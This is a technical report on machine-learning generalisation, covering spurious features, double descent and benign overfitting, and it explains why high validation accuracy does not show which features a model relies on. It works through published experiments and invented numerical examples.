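# Benign overfitting, double descent and spurious features: why high validation performance does not show what a model has learned

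## Overfitting, held-out data and spurious features

In supervised machine learning, a training procedure adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs match the labels on a set of examples. A model overfits when it matches those examples by fitting their quirks, such as labelling mistakes, and so predicts new examples badly. To check for this, researchers usually keep some examples out of training and measure the model's error on them. A low error on these held-out examples means the model predicts well on average for data of the same kind. It does not show which features of the input the predictions depend on, and a feature that predicts the label in one dataset may not do so in another.

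Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of labelled photographs, pasted them onto new backgrounds, and trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. The network classified every training image correctly and reached 97.3% average accuracy on held-out images, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. It was relying heavily on the background, and average accuracy barely reflected this because mismatched images are so rare. A rule that used only the background would score about 95% on images mixed in the training proportions, and getting every waterbird on land wrong would lower average accuracy by little more than one percentage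 point.

The 97.3% is a weighted average. The test set places each kind of bird equally often on land and on water, so that the researchers could measure performance on the rare combinations. They then weighted the results to match the training proportions, which gives the result expected from an ordinary held-out sample. Images in which bird and background agree form the majority groups, and the rest form the minority groups. Worst-group error is the error rate on the group where the model does worst, here 40%. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found that error on the minority groups can rise with model size even while average error falls.

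### What held-out data measure

Practitioners usually divide a dataset at random into three parts. They fit the model's parameters on the training data, use the validation data to make choices such as the model's size or when to stop training, and then measure performance one last time on the test data. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls the split between training and test data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

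A loss is a number that scores how wrong a prediction is, for instance 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one. Validation loss is the average loss over the held-out examples, and it estimates the average loss over the whole source of the data. If m examples are drawn independently from that source after the model is fixed, the loss on each has an expected value equal to the true average. The mean of these losses is therefore an unbiased estimate, and its random error shrinks as m grows. The teaching text *Learning Bounds and the Test Set* (2025) uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound this error. For losses between 0 and 1, the chance that the estimate misses the true average by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2mε²). With 10,000 held-out examples, the estimate is within 1.4 percentage points of the true average at least 95% of the time.

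Training error has no such guarantee, because training adjusts the parameters to make that error small. Using validation error to choose between models weakens its guarantee in the same way, though the effect can be small. In the example above, the margin grows from 1.4 points to about 2.3 for the best of 1,000 models, provided all of them were fixed before anyone looked at the validation data.

The inequality holds however many parameters the model has, and whether it recognises birds or lakes. It requires only that the held-out examples come from the same source as the examples the model will be used on (that they are "in-distribution"). It gives no guarantee under distribution shift, where the later data differ from the training data.

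### The classical account of overfitting

Labels usually contain noise, meaning a part that the inputs cannot predict. Write a label as y = f(x) + ε, where f is the true relation and ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². Now imagine training the same kind of model on many separate samples. At any given input, the expected squared error on a new label splits into three terms:

expected error = bias² + variance + σ²

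Bias is the distance between f(x) and the models' average prediction. Variance measures how much predictions differ from one training sample to another. No model's expected error can be lower than the last term. A straight line fitted to curved data has high bias. A polynomial with as many coefficients as there are data points has high variance because it passes through every point, noise included, and its predictions can change greatly when the sample changes.

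The bias-variance decomposition led researchers to expect a trade-off. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (Neal, 2019) quotes the standard formulation from a 1992 paper by Geman and colleagues: "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". If bias falls and variance rises as models grow, test error should follow a U-shaped curve, high for models too simple to capture the pattern, lowest at some intermediate size, and high again for models flexible enough to fit the noise. The decomposition is algebra and holds for every model, but the U shape also requires variance to keep rising with model size, which does not always happen.

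Ridge regularisation is a classical way to find the bottom of the U-shaped test error curve without changing the model's size. Training minimises the average training loss plus λ times the sum of the squared parameters. A larger λ pulls the parameters towards zero, which increases bias and reduces variance. Practitioners typically pick the λ with the lowest validation loss.

The classical picture also implied that a model that fits its training data exactly will typically do poorly on new data. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a textbook's warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly", but reports that test error can fall a second time in still larger models (double descent).

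### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) challenged that corollary in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They assigned random labels to all the images in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, then trained standard networks on them with unchanged settings. Nothing in a photograph predicts a random label, so a network can get such labels right only by memorising them case by case. The networks got almost all of them right. The table gives accuracies in per cent for networks trained without ridge penalties or other explicit regularisation.

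| Network | Parameters | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

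The first two are convolutional networks, a design suited to images, and the others are fully connected. All four are overparameterised, meaning they have enough adjustable parameters to fit the training data exactly in many different ways. Fitting every training example exactly, including wrongly labelled ones, is called interpolation. The interpolation threshold is the point (in model size, training time or amount of data) at which this first becomes possible. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, with the images cropped as in these experiments, that is roughly 102,000 weights, a small fraction of the number in the networks in the table.

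The result also held on the larger ImageNet dataset, which has about 1.28 million training photographs and 1,000 classes. A bigger Inception network learned 95.20% of a set of random labels, but its test accuracy was 0.11%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. Random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor.

The comparison along the first row unsettled the classical view. The same network reaches zero training error on true and random labels, but its test accuracy is 85.75% with true labels and 9.78% with random ones. Zero training error is therefore almost no guide to test error, and neither is any measure of capacity that depends on the network alone. Rademacher complexity, for example, measures how well a class of models can match random labels. It is near its maximum for these networks, so the error bound that follows from it is too loose to be useful. Explicit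 regularisation does not explain the high test accuracy on true labels either, because Inception already reached 85.75% without it. Random cropping of the images and a ridge-type penalty together gave a useful gain, to 89.05%.

When Zhang and colleagues varied the fraction of CIFAR-10 labels that were randomised, the network again fitted every label, but its test error rose steadily with the fraction until it reached 90%, the error rate of random guessing. The network learned whatever signal remained and memorised the rest. These experiments weaken the case for using training error as a warning sign, but they give no reason to distrust held-out data, because test error rose whenever labels were randomised.

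### Fitted noise and spurious features

Testing on held-out data can detect fitted noise because that noise is specific to the training sample. Suppose a training set contains a photograph of a cat that somebody labelled as a truck, and a network has memorized that label. In a fresh sample, the labelling mistakes fall on other photographs, so memorizing this one doesn't improve the network's accuracy there.

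In the source data, waterbirds usually appear against water. A random split preserves this correlation in the training, validation and test data, so a model that relies on the background gets most held-out images right for the same reason it gets most training images right. Drawing more held-out data from the same source only gives a more precise estimate of that accuracy.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) make the same distinction in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. A rule that works on the training images but fails on a test set from the same source uses "overfitting features", while one that passes that test but fails on data from elsewhere uses "shortcut features". As a demonstration, they trained a small fully connected network on pictures with stars always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures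 with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes could appear in other positions. At least three rules fit the original pictures, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and testing on pictures with the original layout cannot show which one a network uses.

In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) removed all 240 mismatched images from the training set of bird photographs, so that bird and background always matched. A held-out sample of matched images, however large, could not distinguish a model that recognises birds from one that recognises backgrounds. An ordinarily trained network scored 68.4% overall and 33.4% on the worst group when tested on all four combinations of bird and background.

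### Two definitions of "spurious"

Researchers use the word "spurious" loosely. Belkin and colleagues write of large models fitting "spurious patterns", meaning coincidences in the sample, which this report counts as noise. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, whether it arises by coincidence or from a common cause. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, analysed 65 machine-learning papers and found very few that relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, failed to generalise, differed from what a human would use, or caused social harm. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, also report that the field has no unified formal definition.

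Stability matters more than causation in determining what validation scores can show. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which move together because both depend on the moon. Neither causes the other, but the correlation is dependable enough to use for prediction. A feature is core, and in this sense "real", if its relation to the label holds when the data source changes. A spurious feature correlates with the label in the training source, but the correlation can vanish or reverse in other sources.

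Formal work differs in whether the spurious feature, within the training source, carries information about the label that the core feature lacks.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) defines a spurious feature as one that helps to predict the label during training, even when the core feature is already known, but stops helping once the model is in use. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that fits this definition. It identified the hospital from marks such as a metal token on the X-ray and used that hospital's rate of pneumonia in its predictions. In an invented example, half the patients are ill, a sign in the lungs agrees with the diagnosis 80% of the time, the hospital agrees with it 90% of the time, and the two err independently. When they conflict, the hospital is right more than twice as often, so the most accurate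 predictor on data from these hospitals always sides with the hospital. Held-out data from the same hospitals would therefore favour this model, which scores 90%, over one that uses only the lungs and scores 80%. At new hospitals whose marks are unrelated to illness, the first model drops to 50% and the second stays at 80%.

Under the other definition, the core feature already contains all the information the inputs carry about the label. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) uses this definition in its theory. Apart from random noise, the label depends only on the core feature, such as a boat in the foreground. The blue background correlates with the label only because it correlates with the boat. Once the exact relation between boat and label is known, the background adds no information, so a perfect estimator would ignore it, though a model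 fitted to a limited sample may still use it.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, contrast the two situations and give a small numerical example of the second. Each input has 300 numbers. One, the core feature, always equals the label, which is +1 or −1. Another, the spurious feature, agrees with the label in 90% of cases but is ten times as large. The remaining 298 are random noise. Ordinary training favours solutions with small weights, and because the spurious feature is so large, even a small weight on it has a big effect on the output. A linear model trained on 1,000 such examples fitted all of them by using the spurious feature where it agreed with the label and the noise for the rest. On new data, it classified about 90% of examples correctly where the spurious feature agreed with the label and about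 30% where it did not. That averages to about 84% in the training proportions, and accuracy fell below 40% when Puli and colleagues reversed the correlation. A model using only the core feature would have scored 100% on both, so it would have scored higher on a validation set than the trained model, but training did not produce it.

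## Double descent, 2018 to 2020

Zhang and colleagues tested networks that were already large enough to memorise their training sets. In 2018, Belkin and colleagues tracked test error as models grew from too small to fit every training label to far larger than necessary. Test error first fell and then rose, as the classical account predicts. It peaked near the interpolation threshold, then fell again as the models kept growing. Belkin and colleagues called this curve double descent.

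### Earlier sightings

*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the peak to 1989, when Vallet and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to artificial data and varied the number of training examples. The peak depends on the ratio of examples to parameters, so removing training examples while keeping the model fixed has much the same effect as adding parameters. In 1990 Opper and colleagues proved that, in certain settings, error drops as soon as this ratio moves away from one. Skurichina and Duin found in 1998 that adding random features could improve a classifier at the peak. In 2000 Duin plotted error against the number of features on real data and got curves much like those of 2018.

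Some methods have no peak. Duin and Skurichina found none in their experiments with a linear support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between two classes.

Belkin and colleagues found the same curve in neural networks and in random forests, which average many decision trees, and used it to explain why very large models do well. They also suggested why few people had noticed it. Statisticians mostly worked with a small, fixed set of features, or used richer models with regularisation, which flattens the peak. Practitioners usually stop training a neural network once validation error stops improving, often before the network fits every training example. The peak is also narrow, so a researcher who tries only a few model sizes can miss it.

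### The experiments of 2018

The cleanest evidence came from random-features models, two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so that training adjusts only the output weights. Those weights can be found by ordinary linear regression, which a computer can solve exactly at any size, so the results don't depend on when training stops. Belkin and colleagues fitted such models to 10,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and varied the number of features. When more than one set of weights fitted the data exactly, they used the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

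With few features, test error followed the classical U-shaped curve. It peaked at 10,000 features, one per training example, where the model could not classify new digits at all. With more features, error fell steeply and ended up below the lowest point of the U. A kernel method, which in effect uses infinitely many features, did better than models with any finite number. The researchers also found double descent on photographs, house numbers, recorded speech and newsgroup posts.

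The size of the weights followed a similar course, peaking at the threshold and shrinking afterwards. In a one-dimensional example, Belkin and colleagues fitted two curves exactly through the same ten points, using random features that are each flat on one side of a bend and sloped on the other. With 40 features, the curve was jagged and the norm of its coefficients (the square root of their sum of squares, here rescaled for the number of features) was about 695. With 4,000 features, the curve was much smoother and the norm was about 159. A larger family of functions contains more functions that fit the data exactly, and one of them may be smoother.

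They then trained all the weights of two-layer networks on 4,000 digits. The squared loss compares each network's ten outputs, one per class, with target numbers, so there were 40,000 numbers to match. As expected, the peak appeared near 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. The small networks were hard to train reliably, so the researchers started each one from the trained weights of the next smaller one. Without this step, the results varied more, but the peak was still visible.

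Belkin and colleagues used a rule of thumb, multiplying examples by classes, to estimate that a network might need about a billion parameters to fit the ImageNet training set exactly. That looks too high, since the Inception network of Zhang and colleagues learned 95% of a set of random ImageNet labels with far fewer. A classifier only has to give the right class the highest score, which is easier than matching a thousand target numbers per image.

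For random forests, Belkin and colleagues first grew a tree until it fitted every training example, then averaged more and more such trees. Critics later disputed this measure of model size, which combined tree size with the number of trees.

### Why error peaks at the threshold

A made-up regression with one parameter shows the mechanism. Suppose the true relation is y = 2x, and the only training example has x = 0.01 and a label that is 0.1 too high, so y = 0.12. With one parameter and one example, the model is exactly at the threshold. The only slope that fits is 0.12/0.01 = 12, so at x = 1 the model predicts 12 instead of 2. Solving for the slope divided the label error of 0.1 by 0.01, which produced an error of 10 in the prediction.

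More data would fix this. With a second example at x = 1 whose label is 0.1 too low, the least-squares slope is about 1.9. More parameters also help. If the model has only the original example but gains a second input, equal to 1 for that example and irrelevant to the true relation, infinitely many pairs of weights fit exactly. The pair with the smallest sum of squares is about 0.001 for x and 0.12 for the second input. At x = 1, this model predicts about 0 when the second input is 0 and about 0.12 when it is 1, so the error falls from 10 to about 2. The noise has little effect on these predictions, but the model has also lost almost all of the signal because it puts so little weight on x.

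The same thing happens in larger regressions, as *Double Descent Demystified*, a tutorial from ICLR Blogposts, works out. Arrange the training inputs in a matrix with one row per example and one column per feature. The singular value decomposition picks out perpendicular directions in the space of inputs, v₁, v₂ and so on. Each direction vᵣ has a singular value σᵣ, which measures how much the training inputs vary along it, and a matching pattern uᵣ across the training examples. Let e be the part of the training labels that even the best linear model would miss. With no more parameters than examples, the fitted model's prediction at a new input x differs from the best linear prediction by

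Σᵣ (1/σᵣ) · (x·vᵣ) · (uᵣ·e)

A term in this sum becomes very large when the training inputs barely vary along vᵣ, the new input has a sizeable component along vᵣ, and e is closely aligned with uᵣ. The model then extrapolates along a direction for which the training data contained almost nothing except error. The tutorial tests this account on three real datasets and one synthetic one. Deleting the small singular values or restricting the test inputs to the directions in which the training inputs vary most shrinks or removes the peak. The peak also disappears when the labels are an exact linear function of the inputs, because e is then zero.

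Very small singular values are most likely when the number of examples is about equal to the number of parameters. The first few examples in a high-dimensional space mostly point in new directions, so the data vary noticeably along each one. As the number of examples approaches the number of dimensions, the earlier examples already cover nearly all directions, and a new example adds only a little variation along the last one. Beyond that point, further examples add variation along every direction, and the smallest singular value grows again.

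Besides random noise, the leftover e can include curvature that a linear model cannot express and the effect of any input the model lacks, so test error can peak even when the labels are perfectly accurate. Belkin and colleagues saw such a peak in a simulation with 256 noiseless examples, in which each model had only some of the components of the true function.

With penalty λ and n examples, ridge regularisation replaces the factor 1/σ for each singular value σ with σ/(σ² + nλ), which goes to zero instead of infinity as σ shrinks. Even a modest penalty can therefore flatten the peak in test error.

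### Which solution gradient descent finds

Past the interpolation threshold, infinitely many solutions fit the training data exactly, and which one results depends on the training algorithm. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof that, in linear regression, gradient descent started from zero converges to the minimum-norm solution.

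Each step of gradient descent adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to the parameters. Starting from zero, the parameters therefore always remain some combination of the training inputs. Now compare two exact solutions. They make the same predictions on every training input, so their difference is perpendicular to all of those inputs. By Pythagoras' theorem, adding a perpendicular piece to a combination of training inputs makes it longer. The one exact solution that contains no such piece is the shortest, and it is the only one that gradient descent can reach. (The proof requires a small enough step size.)

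This also explains why larger models can have smaller weights. A solution that fits the data with 1,000 features still fits if we add 1,000 more with zero weight, so the smallest norm among solutions that fit the data can only stay the same or fall.

Ordinary training may also favour solutions with small norms in networks that train all their layers, but this is partly conjecture. Belkin and colleagues cite a good deal of experimental evidence for it, and some theory. Hastie and colleagues point out that the link to linear regression holds only when the weights move little from their random starting values, and in that regime the network learns hardly any new features.

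A small norm also does not guarantee a good solution. It helps when the true relation is smooth, as it seems to be for handwritten digits, but in the numerical example of Puli and colleagues, the preference for small weights favoured the spurious feature.

### A formula for the curve

Hastie and colleagues also derived the whole error curve for a simple case. The label is a linear function of p inputs plus noise. The inputs are independent of one another, with mean zero and variance one, a condition called isotropic. Both p and the number of examples n are large, and g = p/n is the number of parameters per example. Let r² be the sum of the squared true parameters, which measures the strength of the signal, and σ² the variance of the noise. The excess error is the expected squared distance between the minimum-norm model's prediction and the true linear function. (Adding σ² gives the error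 on new noisy labels.) It approaches

σ² · g/(1 − g) when g is below 1

r² · (1 − 1/g) + σ² · 1/(g − 1) when g is above 1

Below the threshold, the model has no bias. All of its excess error comes from noise, and this error grows without limit as g approaches 1. Above the threshold, the training inputs span only n of the p dimensions. The model is biased because it cannot learn the part of the signal outside that span, which is on average a fraction 1 − 1/g of the total. As g increases, noise contributes less to the error because the fit spreads it over more parameters.

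The table gives the values for a signal of 5 and a noise variance of 1.

| Parameters per example (g) | Error from missed signal | Error from noise | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | about 10.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | about 4.6 |

A model that always predicted zero would have an excess error of 5. The fitted model does worse than that close to the threshold on either side. Past the threshold, its error falls to a minimum of about 3.5 near g = 1.8, then rises back towards 5. Any value of g below about 0.78 gives a lower error than this minimum, so the second descent never gets as low as the best models below the threshold. The curve also has no first descent, since error starts near zero when g is tiny and rises all the way to the threshold.

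This happens because the setup assumes that every model, however small, already has all the inputs that affect the label. A higher g therefore only leaves fewer examples for estimating each parameter. The second descent can reach a lower error than the first only if the extra parameters add information about the label.

Hastie and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. In one, the label also depends on inputs that the model lacks, and a larger model includes more of them. They assume that the missing share of the signal shrinks as (1 + g)^(−a), where a higher a means that a few features capture most of the signal. With a = 1.5 and the same signal and noise as before, the formula gives a lowest excess error below the threshold of about 4.9, and above it of about 4.3. This small advantage disappears when g becomes very large, because error rises again.

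The other case resembles real data more closely. In it, a few hidden variables determine the label, and each feature is a noisy measurement of them. Every additional feature then helps average out the measurement noise. For natural choices of the settings, error keeps falling past the threshold and is lowest in the limit of infinitely many parameters.

In the isotropic case, ridge regularisation with the best choice of λ gives a lower error than the minimum-norm solution at every value of g. In the hidden-variable case, the best λ shrinks to zero for very large models, so fitting the training data exactly does not increase the error. Work on benign overfitting has since established when this happens. Hastie and colleagues also proved that choosing λ by cross-validation, in which each example takes a turn as held-out data, works as well as knowing the best λ when the dataset is large. Held-out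 data are therefore enough to find and correct this type of overfitting.

### Deep networks

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for double descent in networks closer to those in everyday use. They could not predict where the peak would occur from the number of parameters alone, because the size at which a network first fits its training set also depends on the labels and on how long training lasts. They therefore defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches, on average, a training error of at most a small ε, which they set to 0.1 in practice.

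Their hypothesis compares this number with the number of training examples, n. When effective complexity is well below or well above n, any change that increases effective complexity should reduce test error. When the two are close, the same change may help or hurt. Nakkiran and colleagues call the hypothesis informal because they had no principled way to choose ε and could not specify how close the two must be. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute outright, but it predicts that anything that makes a training set harder to fit will move the peak towards larger models.

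The main experiment used ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The researchers gave 15% of the training images a wrong label and trained versions of many widths, up to the standard one, for 4,000 passes through the data (epochs). As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak at the widths that could only just fit the training set, and fell again. More label noise moved the peak towards larger models, as the hypothesis predicts. So did a larger training set and data augmentation, which adds randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the images.

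With the original CIFAR-10 labels, the ResNets showed only a plateau near the threshold. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, there was a peak even without added noise, and language-translation networks showed one too. OpenAI notes in its summary of the work that the peak is smaller and easy to miss without label noise. Nakkiran and colleagues regard label noise as a stand-in for any structure that the model cannot easily express, which fits the role of e in linear regression.

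They also suggest why the peak occurs. At the threshold, effectively only one network fits the data, and making it fit a few wrong labels ruins its predictions elsewhere. A larger network can fit the data in many ways, some of which fit the wrong labels without harming other predictions. If the errors depend on the particular fit, averaging several networks should reduce them, and in their experiments averaging helped considerably near the threshold. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) reports a similar result with 20% label noise, where averaging the predicted probabilities from eight sampled networks reduced the peak.

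#### Longer training

Effective complexity rises during training, so a large network can pass through the threshold without changing size. Nakkiran and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. The test error of a large ResNet fell, rose as the network began to fit the wrong labels, and then fell again. For medium-sized networks, which barely reached zero training error, test error followed the classical U-shaped curve and was lowest when training stopped early. The smallest networks never came close to fitting all the labels, and their test error kept falling.

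Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) tracked correctly and wrongly labelled examples separately in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*. They gave 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and trained three fully connected networks of different sizes. For the first 100 epochs, the largest network learned only the correct labels. Between then and about epoch 7,000, it also learned the wrong ones, and its test loss rose. After that, its test loss fell again, even though it now fitted the wrong labels well.

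The two smaller networks eventually fitted both sets of labels about as closely as the largest but had no second descent, even after a million epochs, so fitting the noise does not by itself bring test loss back down. As training went on, the networks' internal responses to correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same class grew apart, especially in the later layers. This might explain how a network can store the wrong labels without disturbing its other predictions. However, the middle-sized network separated them about as well as the largest one and its test loss never recovered in the same way, so separation does not fully explain the recovery either.

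#### More data

A larger training set can also worsen performance, because it raises the number of examples a model has to fit. A network well past the threshold on a small dataset may be right at it on a larger one. Nakkiran and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to translate German into English. For some intermediate model sizes, training on 18,000 samples gave a higher test loss than training on 4,000. In image classification, they found model sizes for which four times as many examples made no difference.

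The formula for isotropic features gives the same result. For a model with 1,100 parameters, a signal of 5 and a noise variance of 1, g is 2 and the excess error is 3.5 with 550 examples. With 1,000 examples, g is 1.1 and the error triples to about 10.5. With 2,200, g is 0.5 and the error falls to 1. The error rises between 550 and 1,000 examples because the minimum-norm fit amplifies the noise, even though the additional examples contain useful information.

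#### How often it matters in practice

Many of these effects disappear if training stops at the point of lowest test error. Nakkiran and colleagues found one exception. For ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 with the original labels, test error still peaked at an intermediate model size. They never saw more data increase test error under ideal early stopping, though they knew of no reason why it could not. An ordinary validation set is enough to choose a good stopping point.

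*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that double descent has little direct practical relevance, partly because it generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. Early stopping and similar training practices may explain its absence. However, *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) found it both in random-features theory and in experiments with trained networks for diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step.

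The theory is still much firmer for simple models than for deep ones. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports that mathematicians can describe the peak rigorously in linear regression, random-features models and kernel methods, but that a complete theory remains out of reach.

### More than one peak

With isotropic data, the singular values come close to zero at only one model size, so there is one peak, but less uniform data can produce several. Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob (2026), in *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data*, studied training sets pooled from sources whose inputs differ in scale, as might happen if two hospitals recorded the same measurements in different units. They used linear random-features models and noiseless labels, which rules out the causes of extra peaks that earlier researchers had identified.

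One experiment pooled four groups of 50, 100, 200 and 250 examples, each with inputs on a much smaller scale than the group before. Test error peaked at model sizes of about 50, 150, 350 and 600, which are the running totals of the group sizes. Small errors in the weights have little effect on predictions when the inputs are tiny, so the model fits the group with the largest inputs first. A model with 50 parameters is at the threshold for that group alone, one with 150 is at the threshold for the first two groups together, and so on. Although the labels are accurate, a model with fewer features than input dimensions cannot reproduce them exactly, and the remaining error acts like noise.

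Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob proved that K groups with widely separated scales give K peaks if the inputs have more dimensions than there are training examples. Their experiments with MNIST and CIFAR-10 images matched this result. They used 500 examples, shrank the inputs of one group, and varied how many examples kept their original scale. One peak stayed at 500, while the extra peak moved with that number. Data augmentation can also add peaks. *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent (2026)* reports them in linear regression after adding copies of the examples with some features shuffled.

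Because the groups share a single model, its size can affect them unequally. Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob found that near an extra peak, the error on one group could be many times the error on another, and they recommend measuring each group separately. When the groups differ only in scale, the gap is due to units, because the labels shrink along with the inputs and each group's error is the same fraction of the variance in its own labels. They also report large gaps between groups whose inputs differ in the shape of their variation, which a change of units cannot fully explain.

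## Benign overfitting, 2019 to 2026

In double descent, test error can fall again once a model is large enough to fit every training label, but this alone does not explain how low the error can get. Some of the labels are wrong, and fitting them would be expected to raise test error. Overfitting is benign when the model fits noisy labels exactly and its test error is still close to the best achievable.

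Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when overfitting is benign for the minimum-norm solution. It depends on how much the inputs vary in different directions, where a direction is a weighted combination of the inputs. The data need a few high-variance directions that carry the signal, and far more low-variance directions in which the model can store the noise. New inputs barely vary along the low-variance directions, so the noise stored there has little effect on the model's predictions.

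### How junk directions absorb noise

An invented regression has 100 training examples and 10,001 inputs, which are independent and Gaussian with mean zero. One input, the signal, has variance 1, and the label equals this input plus noise of variance σ². The other 10,000 inputs are junk, each with variance 0.001 and unrelated to the label.

The squares of one example's 10,000 junk values add up to about 10. Multiplying the matching junk values of two different examples and adding the products typically gives a total of only about 0.1 in size, because positive and negative products mostly cancel. The junk values therefore identify each training example almost uniquely, and the model can use them to correct one label at a time. If the signal leaves an error of e on one training label, adding e/10 times that example's junk values to the junk weights raises its prediction by (e/10) × 10 = e,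 so the model fits the label. The prediction for any other input changes by only about (e/10) × 0.1, or e/100.

The model makes 100 such corrections. On a new input, the corrections' effects have random signs, so their variances add up to 100 × (σ/100)² = σ²/100. The model has fitted every label exactly, and fitting the noise adds only about 1% of the noise variance to its expected squared error.

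The junk also changes the weight on the signal. Each correction adds (e/10)² × 10 = e²/10 to the sum of squared weights, which the minimum-norm solution makes as small as possible. It therefore picks the signal weight w that minimises w² plus a tenth of the squared errors left for the junk to fit. Multiplying by 10 gives

(sum of squared errors left by the signal) + 10·w²

This is ridge regression on the signal alone, with an implicit total penalty of 10, or λ = 0.1 per example. The squared signal values add up to about 100, so the fit keeps about 100/(100 + 10), or 91%, of the true weight. The missing 9% adds about 0.008 to the expected squared error, and noise in the signal weight adds about 0.8% of σ². The shrinkage adds little error here, but in other data it can move weight onto a spurious feature.

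If the junk instead consists of 200 directions with variance 0.05 each, its total variance is still 10, and so is the typical sum of squares for one example. But the products for two different examples now typically total about 0.7, so correcting the prediction for one training example disturbs the predictions for the other 99 much more, and the model needs larger weights to compensate. The absorbed noise adds about 100% of the noise variance to the error, compared with about 50% if the corrections did not interfere with one another. The total error on new noisy labels is therefore about twice the lowest possible.

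Both results agree with the formula of Hastie and colleagues, in which noise adds σ²/(g − 1) to the test error for a model with g parameters per example. If we count only the junk features, g is 100 in the first case and 2 in the second.

### The theorem and its two effective ranks

For the general result, choose perpendicular directions that are uncorrelated with one another and list their variances from largest to smallest as λ₁, λ₂, and so on. Set aside the first k directions and call the rest the tail. Bartlett and colleagues measure the tail with two effective ranks:

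r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …)

The effective rank r is the tail's total variance divided by its largest single variance. The effective rank R is the square of the total divided by the sum of the squared variances. Both estimate how many directions effectively share the tail's variance. If the tail has m directions with equal variance, both equal m. If it has one direction of variance 1 and 100 of variance 0.01, r is 2 and R is about 4, because one direction holds half of the variance.

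Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least b·n, where n is the number of training examples and b is a constant above 1. If k* is larger than a certain fraction of n, or if no such k exists, the expected excess error is at least a fixed fraction of the noise variance, and overfitting is not benign. Otherwise, the cost of fitting the noise is, up to constant factors,

σ² · (k*/n + n/R_{k*})

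A separate bound on the distortion of the signal grows with r₀/n, where r₀ is the total variance of all directions divided by the largest variance in any one direction. Overfitting is benign when k*/n, n/R_{k*} and r₀/n all approach zero as n grows.

A small k*/n prevents ordinary overfitting in the high-variance directions, where the model estimates weights much as classical regression would and each weight adds about σ²/n to the error. A small n/R_{k*} means that the noise absorbed by the tail has little effect on new predictions. With 200 junk directions, that effect was too large. A small r₀/n means that the tail doesn't shrink the signal too much. This last condition fails in a third version of the example, with a million junk directions of variance 0.001. Together they act like a penalty of 1,000, so the fit keeps only 100/(100 + 1,000), or 9%, of the signal weight.

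| Junk directions | Variance of each | r₀/n | n/R₁ | Signal weight kept | Error added by noise in the junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 91% | 1% of σ² |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.5 | about 95% | 101% of σ² |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.0001 | 9% | 0.01% of σ² |

The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so it gives only the scale of the error. In the second row, for instance, n/R₁ is 0.5 but the actual error is twice that.

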